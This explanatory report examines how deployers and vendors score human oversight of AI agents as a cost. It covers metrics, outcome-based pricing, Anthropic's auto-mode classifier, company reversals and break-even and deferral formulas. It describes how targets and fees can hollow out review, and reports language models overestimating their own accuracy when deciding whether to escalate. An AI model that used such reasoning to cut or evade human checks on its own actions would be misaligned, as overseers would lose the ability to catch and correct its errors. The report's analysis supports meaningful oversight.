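# Human oversight as a cost to minimize in AI agent deployments

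## What does it mean to score human oversight as a cost?

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or issuing refunds. Human oversight is the work of people who check what the agent does and can change, stop or undo its actions. Organizations that use agents pay for this work and have started to measure it, often as the minutes people spend on each decision and the share of cases that reach a person. Scoring oversight as a cost means treating a fall in either number as an improvement.

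People still do much of this work. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems and found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). However, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe agents as systems that act "with only limited human oversight".

### A refund agent and its dashboard

For example, DeepL, a translation company that also sells an agent for office work, describes how its agent handles a refund. The agent takes the details from the customer's ticket, finds the subscription in the account system, reads the dates and plan from the billing system and compares them with the refund policy. It then starts the cancellation and calculates the refund. The customer-service team can set the agent to pause at this point and show a summary for a person to approve.

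The deployer is the organization that uses the agent, as distinct from the company that built it. The reviewer is the person who checks, approves or overrides the agent's decision. The pause is an approval prompt, in which the agent asks a person to permit one specific action before taking it. Escalation means the agent hands a case or decision to a person, for instance because the sum is large or the customer disputes the policy.

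Suppose an online shop deploys such an agent and receives 1,000 refund requests in a week, each requiring one decision. The agent settles 800 alone and escalates the other 200 to reviewers, with a proposed outcome for each. The reviewers spend three minutes on each proposal. Twenty of the proposals are wrong, and the reviewers stop 15 of them. They also reject five proposals that were right. The manager's dashboard shows minutes per decision and escalation rate with downward arrows, and resolution rate with an upward one.

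| Metric | Formula | The shop's week | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per decision | reviewer minutes ÷ all decisions the agent makes or proposes | 600 ÷ 1,000 = 0.6 | down |
| Escalation rate | cases the agent hands to a person ÷ all cases | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% | down |
| Resolution rate | cases on record as finished without a person ÷ all cases | 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80% | up |
| Override rate | decisions the reviewer changes or rejects ÷ all reviewed decisions | 20 ÷ 200 = 10% | not shown |
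| Catch rate | wrong or harmful actions the reviewer stops ÷ wrong or harmful actions put before the reviewer | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% | not shown |

The shop could halve its minutes per decision, from 0.6 to 0.3, by escalating 100 cases instead of 200, or by escalating all 200 and cutting the review time for each to 90 seconds. Escalating fewer cases lets a hundred more proposals through without review, which is harmless if they were right. With shorter reviews, reviewers see as many errors as before but have half the time to find them. Escalating fewer cases also improves the other two figures on the dashboard, taking the escalation rate to 10% and the resolution rate to 90%. None of the three figures shows whether more errors got through.

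The shop's software can log the first four metrics automatically. The catch rate is harder to measure because someone has to know independently which proposals were wrong. One method is to plant known errors, called seeded test cases, among the real cases and count how many the reviewers find. Even then, the catch rate leaves out any mistakes among the 800 refunds that the agent settled alone, because reviewers never saw those refunds.

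The rates vendors report depend on how they define the common metrics. Microsoft's metrics reference for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, divides both resolutions and escalations by "engaged" sessions, which exclude people who go no further than the greeting. Its guide to deflection (the share of requests that customers settle by self-service instead of reaching a person) counts a session as resolved if the customer, when asked whether the answer helped, says yes or doesn't reply. A customer who gives up at that question therefore raises the resolution rate. Microsoft's *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel* also warns that the two products calculate similarly named rates differently, since one may count several sessions where the other counts a single conversation.

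Two other terms in the metrics reference are easy to misread. The touchless rate is the share of transactions that an agent completes with no human intervention. Average handle time runs from the start of a session to its resolution, so it can be long even when no reviewer has done any work. None of the more than fifty entries in the reference measures the share of agent errors that reviewers stop.

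An agent's escalation rate depends on what counts as an escalation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, in which a customer-service agent handled 11,069 chats under the supervision of human workers. The workers took over 7,195 of them, an escalation rate of 65%. In 1,362 of those chats, the worker stepped in before any algorithm raised a flag. A dashboard that counted only the algorithm's escalations would show a rate of about 53%.

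### Three arrangements of oversight

The same metric can describe quite different work, depending on the person's role in overseeing the agent. When a person must approve each action, the agent stops and waits every time. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a system that pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. More actions mean more waiting and a greater risk that the reviewer grows tired of the prompts, a familiar complaint among users of coding agents.

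Escalating only selected cases spares the reviewer most of this burden. The agent works alone until a rule, a risk signal or the customer sends the case to a person. How well this protects against errors depends on which cases are selected. In the clinical-audit test in *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the agent attaches a confidence score to each finished audit, and people review those that score below a threshold. An error in an audit with a high score never reaches a reviewer.

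The third arrangement is monitoring with the power to interrupt, where the agent works without waiting for approval and a person steps in when something looks wrong. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users of Claude Code let it work for long periods instead of approving each step, yet interrupt it more often during complex tasks. A cost dashboard is poorly suited to monitoring, because someone who watches closely for an hour and finds nothing wrong adds an hour to the total without producing a visible result.

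Deployers combine these arrangements. Taobao's workers could watch the agent's chats and take over whenever they chose, but they could not watch every chat, so Alibaba added an algorithm that escalated the risky ones.

### Recording the cost, setting a target, paying for a reduction

Recording what review costs is ordinary bookkeeping. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking computing costs, calculates that a reviewer paid $35 an hour who spends two minutes on an approval costs $1.17 per action. Salesforce counts how often the agent on its help site hands customers off to support engineers, and separately counts customers who wanted a person from the start. It publishes these measures without a target level for hand-offs. A deployer needs such figures to decide how many reviewers to employ.

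A target goes further, because it sets the direction in which managers should move the number. Microsoft's deflection guide advises customers to reduce the escalation rate, on the grounds that support from a person costs around $5 to $10, against about 50 cents for a session the agent resolves. ServiceNow's *Self-Solve Performance page in Assistant analytics* says its metrics help reduce the need for live support. Davies Meyer's *Botsitting*, a marketing page, gives "ideal" ranges of under two minutes per approval and under 5% of outputs that a person has to modify or reject. The second range is in effect a ceiling on corrections. If 10% of an agent's outputs are wrong, reviewers can stay within it only by letting at least half of the errors through.

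Some targets have a better rationale. In the Google Cloud post *The KPIs that actually matter for production AI agents*, Fateh and Liu (2026) measure the time between the agent's completion of a task and a person's approval. If review takes longer than doing the task by hand, they reason, the friction outweighs the value. This is a fair test of whether the agent is worth having, but a poor test of the reviewer, since a long gap can also mean that nobody has picked the item up. Fateh and Liu saw this when the agent fully owned a documentation bug. The team was unsure who should verify the fix, and the work took longer.

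Someone's income can depend on how much human oversight an agent receives. This happens through a contract when a vendor charges for each case its agent finishes without a person. It can also happen through wages. Taobao paid its workers by the chat. For chats that only people could handle, it multiplied the pay by a coefficient for service quality. For chats open to the agent, it paid by volume, whether the worker handled the chat or supervised the agent. The scheme set no target for supervision, but workers earned nothing for spending an extra minute watching the agent.

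The dispute is about targets and payments, and it turns largely on what else goes into the score. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a formula for the expected cost of a case that makes the choice visible. In simplified notation:

cost = a × D + (h − a) × E + p × M

Here D is the number of decisions in the case, E is the number that go to a person, and M is the number of wrong decisions that the agent takes without escalating. A decision costs a if the agent takes it alone and h, a larger sum, if it escalates. The penalty for each error that no person saw is p. If p is zero, the lowest-cost policy is never to escalate, and a dashboard that treats review only as a number to reduce is equivalent to setting p to zero. Chatrath and colleagues avoid this in a different way, by looking for the lowest-cost oversight policy among those that reach a stated reliability. In their test, two agents with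 nearly equal accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%, needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases respectively to reach the same 76% target. The lower review rate is a real saving in this test because both agents meet the same reliability target.

Both methods depend on a figure for how well reviewers perform. The formula in *The Stochastic Gap* counts errors only in decisions that skip review, as if reviewers made none. Chatrath and colleagues let a deployer assume a success rate for review instead of measuring it, though they also calculate the lowest rate at which the deployment would still qualify. If pressure to work faster makes reviewers worse, neither calculation will reflect the change until someone measures their work.

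### The conditions for meaningful oversight

Whether a target can do harm depends on what a reviewer needs to be effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and derives four conditions a person must meet to oversee effectively. The paper uses "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms.

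The person needs "epistemic access", which means knowing enough about the situation to recognize a risk and to know what would avert it. The refund reviewer has to see the order history and the policy as well as the agent's summary. The person also needs "causal power", a real ability to intervene. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. A job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander fails this condition. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk and having no conflicting interest that gets in the way. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

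A time target first limits the reviewer's information. Cutting a review from three minutes to ninety seconds may leave time to read only the summary and not the order history. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as a threat to information and, in extreme cases, to the power to intervene, such as when the reviewer has only a split second to override. They also list exhaustion, which weakens self-control, information and intentions. A target that raises the number of reviews per shift could plausibly exhaust reviewers.

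A target for reducing escalations limits reviewers' power to intervene, because they cannot stop a refund that is never sent to them. But it can also help. Sterz and colleagues list preselecting cases as one way to improve a reviewer's understanding of the situation, since a reviewer with fewer cases can give each one more attention. The effect of a lower escalation rate therefore depends on which cases are no longer escalated.

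Either target can affect reviewers' intentions once their pay or appraisal depends on it. Sterz and colleagues describe the role conflict of a hiring manager who must guard against unfairness and also invite only the best candidates; a refund reviewer with a quota is in a similar position. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming as a cost-benefit decision that is rational even for a careful person when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. Sterz and colleagues also point out that reviewers who must file a report after each override may let through outputs they would otherwise have changed. A time limit makes that report a greater burden. Better job design may help, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely.

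### Waste or check

One answer to the dispute is that the score removes waste, because pressure to reduce human minutes and escalations eliminates sign-offs that caught few problems. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, observes that a supervisor who can follow one agent in detail cannot follow hundreds. A deployer therefore has to weigh the attention each interruption takes against the risk of letting the agent proceed. *Agent-Native Applications* adds that overly frequent or hurried approval requests can lower the quality of review.

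The opposing answer is that scoring oversight as a cost removes the check it provides. On the shop's dashboard, a reviewer who approves everything looks more efficient than one who reads the order history. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that working with agents already wears down the judgement and skill that oversight requires, and that current designs make this worse. They want deployers to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and to reward good oversight.

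Mitchell and colleagues agree with the defenders of the score that expert attention is scarce and should be reserved for decisions that need human judgement. The two sides disagree about whether a deployer under pressure to reduce minutes and escalations will cut the reviews that catch nothing or the ones that are easiest to cut.

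## How do agent products and contracts put a price on human involvement?

A vendor that charges for each case its agent finishes usually earns nothing when an employee takes over. The lost fee is the price the contract puts on human involvement.

In *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, Sierra describes charging for the results its agents achieve. These results include a resolved conversation, an extra sale and a customer who decides not to cancel. Sierra and the deployer agree on the criteria for each result in advance. If the agent escalates the case or leaves it unresolved, Sierra usually charges nothing. For simple work such as routing customers to the right department, it also offers to charge per conversation, whatever the result.

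### What counts as a resolution

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, charges $0.99 for each "outcome" its agent, Fin, delivers. The basic outcome is a resolution, which Fin's pricing page defines in detail.

1. Fin has to give an answer. A reply to a greeting does not count, and neither does a clarifying question that the customer ignores.
2. If the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks", Intercom records a confirmed resolution. If the customer asks a follow-up question or asks for a person, the issue is still open, and the test starts again with Fin's next answer.
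3. If the customer leaves without asking for more help, Intercom records an assumed resolution after 24 hours of silence.
4. Intercom charges $0.99 for either kind of resolution, once per conversation.
5. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the charge, even in a later billing period.

Intercom confirms on the same page that it bills when a frustrated customer reads Fin's answer and leaves, but not when Fin detects the frustration and hands the customer to a person. Under its rule on clarifying questions, Intercom also charges if the customer gives up after Fin guesses at an answer, but not if the customer gives up after Fin asks what they meant.

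Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* also describes a case in which the customer did ask for a person. A deployer can set Fin to collect information before it connects the customer to an employee. If the customer stops replying at that point, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. For phone calls, Intercom counts an outcome when the call ends after the caller has asked a question and received at least one answer, and under that wording a caller who hangs up because the answer was useless also counts as an outcome.

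### Recorded and true resolution rates

Suppose a deployer's customers start 1,000 conversations with Fin in a week. In 330 of them, the customer asks for a person or Fin escalates, and Intercom charges nothing. In 270, the customer confirms that the answer helped. In the other 400, the customer reads an answer, leaves and doesn't return to the conversation. Intercom counts the last two groups as 670 resolutions, a rate of 67%, and charges $663.30 before any monthly fee. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) gives the same rate as the average across Fin's customers.

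Some of the 400 got what they needed, and others gave up. If f is the share who gave up, then:

recorded rate = (confirmed + silent) ÷ all

true rate = (confirmed + (1 − f) × silent) ÷ all

The gap between the two is f multiplied by the share of conversations that end in silence, here 40%.

| Silent exits that were failures (f) | Recorded rate | True rate | Fee per true resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
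| 0% | 67% | 67% | $0.99 |
| 10% | 67% | 63% | $1.05 |
| 25% | 67% | 57% | $1.16 |
| 50% | 67% | 47% | $1.41 |

The recorded rate can also rise while the service gets worse. Suppose f is 25% and the deployer makes the route to a person harder to find, so that 50 customers who would have asked for one leave instead. The recorded rate rises to 72% and Intercom's fees rise by $49.50, but the true rate stays at 57% and 50 more people go without help.

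Intercom does not publish a value for f, and research on human-staffed chat suggests it may not be small. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) examined customers who typed a question while waiting in a queue and wrote nothing after an employee picked it up. They made up 24.4% of conversations at one American telecommunications company. A model that read the text classified 51.8% of them as people who had already left, and the rest as people who had received help and not acknowledged it. As far as the researchers know, all companies count both groups as served. The 51.8% figure does not apply to Fin, because these customers gave up before they had any answer, but a deployer can use the same method to estimate f by reading a sample of silent exits or training a model to read them. It would need its own data, because the ambiguous share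 of conversations ranged from 3% to 70% across 17 companies.

### Who notices a wrong answer

The vendors argue that charging by result protects the deployer. Under older pricing models, a company paid for software licences that nobody used or for computing that achieved nothing. "The value comes from the outcome, not the activity," Intercom's O'Reilly says in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, adding that charging by result also protected Intercom's business. A vendor that charges a licence fee per employee loses revenue if its agent reduces the number of employees. Sierra makes the same point about its older competitors and concludes that its own incentives match the deployer's.

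Charging by result also gives the vendor a reason to keep improving the agent. Intercom says in Built In's *In an AI-Driven Economy, What Are Customers Actually Paying For?* that its revenue suffers immediately if it lets customers struggle after setup. A deployer that is unhappy with the answers can also pause Fin or change vendor. In the example above, if a quarter of the silent exits are failures, Intercom earns $99 a week from those failures. Losing the account would cost it about $34,000 a year, so no sensible vendor would knowingly risk the account for that revenue.

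This argument holds for failures that the deployer sees. How widely it applies depends on who notices an error and whether they notice in time to affect the bill.

| What happens | Who can notice, and when | Intercom's charge |
|---|---|---|
| The customer sees that the answer is wrong and asks for a person | The customer, during the chat | None |
| The customer sees that the answer is wrong and leaves | The customer at once; the deployer later, if at all | $0.99, unless the customer returns to the same conversation |
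| An employee sees that the answer is wrong and takes over before the customer asks | The employee, during the chat | $0.99 |
| Fin grants a refund that the policy does not allow, and the customer says thanks | The deployer, if someone audits the refund | $0.99 |

The vendor loses its fee straight away only if the customer complains in the chat. A deployer might eventually connect lost customers or repeat phone calls with bad answers, but a high recorded resolution rate suggests that the answers are good. An error in the customer's favour is even harder to find, because it is recorded as a confirmed resolution. The deployer also has a reason not to look too closely, since at Microsoft's estimate of $5 to $10 for support from a person, it saves several times Fin's fee whenever a conversation ends without one. The interests of vendor and deployer are therefore aligned, as Sierra says, but the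 customer who gave up is not a party to their contract.

bosbeest (2025), in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a thread on Intercom's user forum, complained about the charge for stepping in. The poster's company supplies photo equipment to venues such as theme parks, which lose money as soon as it breaks. When employees saw Fin give a stressed customer the wrong instructions, they took over, and Intercom billed the conversation as a Fin resolution. To avoid the fee they would have had to let the customer work through the wrong steps and then ask for a person. By the poster's account, Intercom designed the rule to stop deployers from stepping in just before a customer confirms a good answer. An Intercom support engineer replied in May 2025 that stepping in should count as good judgment and not be penalized. However, under the rules that Sher sets out, a conversation still counts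 as resolved if an employee takes it over after Fin has answered and before Fin has escalated it.

Ninety-nine cents is unlikely to stop a deployer from helping a customer in trouble. The effect on the records may matter more, because when an employee fixes the agent's mistake, the case is recorded as a success for the agent.

### Paid handoffs

Until March 12, 2026, Intercom charged only for resolutions. It now also charges $0.99 for a "Procedure handoff", which occurs when Fin completes the steps of a Procedure and then hands over to a person as the deployer planned. A Procedure is a multi-step process that the deployer designs, such as changing a subscription or handling a disputed payment. Intercom's stated reason for the new charge is that some deployers' policies and oversight needs require an employee to confirm the agent's work, and that full automation "isn't always appropriate".

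In the refund shop described earlier, the agent settled 800 requests alone and passed 200 to reviewers. If all 800 counted as resolutions, the vendor would have earned $792 under the old pricing, and up to $198 more if it had persuaded the shop to drop its reviewers. Under the new pricing, the vendor earns $990 with or without reviewers, provided that the shop builds the review into a Procedure, so the vendor no longer has a reason to discourage review.

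For the shop, though, sending a refund to a reviewer now costs $0.99 on top of the reviewer's time, which used to be the only cost. The shop can avoid the fee by entering its instruction in the settings as a general escalation rule for all conversations, because Intercom treats handoffs under those rules as a safety net and does not bill for them.

The old incentive also remains wherever nobody planned the handoff. Intercom still earns nothing when a customer asks for a person or when Fin cannot answer, cases in which the need for a person becomes clear only during the conversation. Planned handoffs still do not count toward Fin's resolution rate, so a manager with a target for that rate has the same reason as before to remove a planned review.

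Intercom charges much more for some handoffs in Fin's sales version. According to Sher, the fee is $9.99 when Fin finds that a prospect meets the deployer's criteria and passes them on, for instance to book a call with the sales team. Intercom charges the same when Fin sends the prospect to sign up without a salesperson, so the fee is for finding a likely buyer. It is still ten times what Intercom earns when Fin hands a disputed payment to a reviewer.

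### Metrics that vendors recommend and advertise

Vendors also influence oversight through the metrics they recommend, even when no fee depends on them. Fateh and Liu's Google Cloud framework includes "output friction", which is how often a person has to take over a task the agent started. They read a high rate as a sign of a trust problem and suggest that such an agent may work better if it acts only when called on. They also describe support tickets that an agent handles without escalation as a direct cost reduction.

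But the same framework also has measures that count failures against the agent, including how often people later undo its work and the cost per successful task. An agent that costs $0.10 per run and fails half the time costs $0.20 per success. The fee per true resolution in the table above corrects Fin's price in the same way. Both measures are better than just counting escalations, though they still depend on somebody finding out that the agent failed.

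In coding, vendors advertise how long an agent can work before it needs a person. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user to approve commands by default. In its newer auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look harmful. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Vorwerck writes that reviewing every command "becomes the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

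The ninefold figure measures saved attention, not whether any of the missing interruptions would have stopped a mistake. Anthropic also reports that in its internal evaluations, the classifier caught more dangerous actions than developers did by hand.

The customers in Vorwerck's article also chose to keep some interruptions, depending on the task. A single average across all usage doesn't show these choices. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches the mode off and checks each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, who works on cloud systems at the software company Gusto, verifies every action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be.

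### Companies that brought people back

Deployers tend to publish the results they have reached rather than the targets they set for their managers. Salesforce has been unusually open about a handoff rate that turned out to be too low. Bernard Slowey, who led the launch of the agent on its help site, told VentureBeat that the team was "literally high fiving each other" when only 1% of conversations went to a person. The team then read the conversations and found that frustrated customers were asking for a person while the agent kept trying to help them. Salesforce made it easier to reach an engineer, and the handoff rate rose to about 5%. Its chief digital officer, Joe Inzerillo, said that customer satisfaction went up as a result. Both executives work for a company that sells this agent, but their account is more believable because they were admitting to a mistake.

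Salesforce's resolution rate also needs careful interpretation. Salesforce's *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations* put it at more than 84%. VentureBeat reported the same rate but only a 5% fall in support cases. Growth in demand could explain some of the difference. Many of the resolved questions would also probably never have reached an engineer, because customers would have searched the help pages instead. When the agent had handled 2.6 million conversations, Salesforce gave a rate of 63%. The drop could reflect harder questions, a stricter definition or worse answers, but readers can't determine which from the rate alone.

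Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-known reversal. Its 2024 announcement, which appears in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and cut the time customers took to resolve their problems from 11 minutes to under 2. For quality, it reported 25% fewer repeat inquiries and satisfaction on a par with human agents. In May 2025, however, the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality, according to *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025).

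Klarna's reversal was small. Ivanova reports that the new scheme had two people in it at that point, and that a spokesperson still called the company "very much" AI-first. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* mentions the agents Klarna already outsourced, so the company was also thinking of its existing human support. The episode is good evidence that Klarna's chief executive thought cost had weighed too heavily, but weaker evidence that people replaced the assistant.

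In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports that the bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, while union members said that calls were rising and team leaders had to answer phones. These claims could both be true if the bot took some calls while demand grew faster. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The Finance Sector Union's *WIN* reports that management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. The bank misjudged how much work remained for people, but the case provides little evidence about how well anyone reviewed the bot's answers.

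Ford's case is closer to oversight because the work was quality control. In June 2026, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI quality-control tools fell short of expectations (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*). Hiring managers in finance, law and other fields also told the staffing firm Robert Half that they had refilled jobs after AI-related cuts because the roles needed human oversight or skills such as quality control.

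Nobody knows how common such reversals are. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) cites studies in which roughly a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision, though regretting a decision is different from reversing it. In a Gartner survey reported by CX Today, only 31% of service leaders were planning AI-driven staff reductions. The published cases are also a skewed sample. Lucy Beaumont, an executive at the employment-testing company SHL, told Bussewitz that some companies reverse quietly. Companies whose cuts worked out have no reversal to report.

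## When does less human review make a deployment safer or better?

A review improves the outcome only if the reviewer stops something that would have gone wrong. A reviewer who approves every proposal adds expense and delay without preventing any errors. Reviewers also reject some good work, and checking harmless actions leaves them less time for dangerous ones. On this view, less review can make a deployment both cheaper and safer.

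### The break-even rule

Four numbers determine whether a review pays for itself. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the catch rate and c the cost of a review. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, the deployer pays c, and a harmful action still gets through with probability 1 − d. Review is therefore the cheaper choice when

c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

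which simplifies to

p × L × d > c

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives an equivalent rule for checking figures that software has read from invoices and bank statements. Lonkar's version uses the error rate after review, which can include errors the reviewer introduces. If that rate or the cost of review is high enough, review is never worthwhile, however low the software's confidence.

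Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, and 1% of them are harmful. Each harmful action costs $2,000, and each review costs $2. With no review, the 100 harmful actions cost $200,000. Reviewing every action costs $20,000, so reviewers have to stop at least 10% of the harmful actions to cover their cost.

| Catch rate | Loss averted | Cost of review | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $120,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
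| 13.6% | $27,200 | $20,000 | $7,200 |
| 5% | $10,000 | $20,000 | −$10,000 |

At a catch rate of 5%, the deployer spends two dollars on review for each dollar of loss averted and would be better off without review.

At 13.6%, whether review is worthwhile depends on how often reviewers reject good work. In the refund shop, they rejected five of the 180 correct proposals. At that rate, they would reject 275 of the 9,900 harmless actions here. The net benefit of $7,200 disappears if each wrongful rejection costs more than about $26 in delay and rework.

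*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) compares partial automation with reviewing every payment. Automation saves the cost of the skipped reviews, and the software blocks some fraud that reviewers would have missed. But the company loses money to fraud that reviewers would have caught, and the software blocks some legitimate customers. Automation looks better in this comparison the worse reviewers are at spotting fraud.

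But a low catch rate is also a reason to improve review. In the example, each additional percentage point of catch rate averts $2,000 in losses a month. If the deployer doubled its spending to $4 per review and the catch rate rose from 5% to 60%, review would avert $80,000 more than it cost each month, whereas abolishing review would save a net $10,000.

Better reviewers can also make it safe to review less. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered their assumed success rate for reviewers from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases needing review rose by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%. Under the lower assumption, 311 of the 496 policies they examined sent every case to a person. A manager who wants fewer escalations might therefore do well to first give reviewers more time or better information.

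The break-even rule leaves out what the deployer learns from reviews, including the value of p. Lonkar calculates that it takes about 2,995 independent checks with no errors to show, with 95% confidence, that an error rate is below one in a thousand. At 200 reviews a week, the refund shop would need 15 weeks. The checks must also be accurate, because reviewers who catch only 13.6% of errors would report few even if the agent made many.

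### Choosing which actions to review

Most deployers can review some actions and not others. Suppose 80 of the 100 harmful actions are among 1,000 that the deployer can recognize as risky, such as large payments, and the other 20 are among the remaining 9,000.

| Catch rate | Net benefit of reviewing the 1,000 risky actions | Net benefit of reviewing the other 9,000 | Chance of harm above which a review pays |
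|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $94,000 | $6,000 | 0.17% |
| 13.6% | $19,760 | −$12,560 | 0.74% |
| 5% | $6,000 | −$16,000 | 2% |

With a catch rate of 13.6%, the deployer can cut 90% of its reviews and raise the net benefit from $7,200 to $19,760. This is the strongest argument for a lower escalation rate, and it holds even if the remaining reviews get no better. With a catch rate of 60%, the same cut would cost the deployer $6,000 a month. With a catch rate of 5%, reviewing every action loses money, but reviewing only the risky ones still yields a net benefit.

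The gain depends on cutting the right reviews. If the deployer with a 13.6% catch rate dropped 90% of its reviews at random, the net benefit would fall to $720. The dashboard would show a 10% escalation rate whether the deployer cut the right reviews or cut at random.

In 1970, Chow published a general rule for this kind of choice, for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives its modern form. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and a smaller amount, c, for declining, the system should decline whenever the probability of its best answer is 1 − c or less. When the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer only if it is more than 80% sure. In the example above, a review costs a thousandth of the loss from a harmful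 action, so the agent should proceed alone only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the action is harmless. This is the break-even rule with a perfect reviewer, because Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for declining and ignores mistakes a person might make afterwards.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tests Chow's rule on a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. The paper weights a missed warm day 100 times as heavily as a review, and a false alarm three times as heavily. If the reviewer is perfect, a person should therefore check a prediction of safe water when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a warning only when that chance is above 33%.

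Over 1,208 test days, Chow's rule sent 31% of days to review, and its total cost averaged 0.416 per day, measured in units of the cost of one review. A hand-built rule sent 74.8% of days to review, including 93.2% of the days on which the model was wrong, but it cost 1.244 per day, about twice as much as an automatic policy with no review (0.596). Reviewing accounted for about 0.75 of the 1.244, and the few errors that nobody reviewed accounted for the rest. The costs are illustrative, but the result shows that a policy can send most errors to reviewers and still be worse than no review.

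Unfamiliar conditions can reverse this result. When Yu and colleagues applied the model to ten other river stations, their test for unfamiliar data flagged every case. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, assuming that reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

Chow's rule also needs a reliable estimate of how likely the agent is to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight language models on decisions such as approving loans and moderating comments. They gave each model the accuracy of the information behind its prediction and recorded how often it escalated. If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, a model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. Without instructions on how to weigh errors against escalations, GPT-5-mini escalated half the time at an accuracy of about 53%,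 while two other models still escalated more than half the time at close to 100%. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the models' estimates of their own accuracy were too high in 201 of 304 comparisons.

These are small or older models, and training can at least partly fix the problem. One of them, after being trained to calculate the expected cost, made the right choice in almost every test, including on a type of decision it hadn't been trained on. Its share of right choices fell to about 84% when it wasn't given the accuracy figure, as is usual in real deployments.

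### When a person would do better

Sending a case to a person helps only if the person handles it better than the agent would have. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) builds this condition into the model's decision about whether to pass on a case, an approach it calls learning to defer. It gives the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule, which passes on cases when the model is uncertain, would send these to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer.

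In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove that if all errors are equally bad, the best policy is to hand a case to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. A deployer can also count the expert's time against handing over a case. Their method trains the model and the deferral policy together, so the model can concentrate on cases where the expert is weak.

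Yu and colleagues show that human review raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases that reach review. In their river test, the break-even accuracy was about 93%, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would have made the decisions less accurate. Such a reviewer might still be worth having if the errors they avoided were the more serious ones.

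Learning to defer describes a hand-off, where a person takes the case and decides afresh, better than it describes an approval prompt, where the person sees the agent's proposal and has to find what is wrong with it. Someone who would do the task badly alone may still notice an obviously wrong sum, and an expert may approve a plausible proposal without thinking. Deployers therefore need to measure how often reviewers catch errors in the actual review process, because a reviewer's general skill is a poor guide to this.

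### Counting the cost of a whole workflow

The cost formula in *The Stochastic Gap* extends the choice to cases with many steps. It adds a cost a for each decision the agent takes alone, a higher cost h for each one that goes to a person, and a penalty, now written λ, for each error the agent makes alone. A deployer estimates how many decisions will go to a person by adding up how often a typical case reaches each stage where a person has to decide. In the paper, these are stages with few past examples, stages where past cases went in many different directions, and stages that involve large sums.

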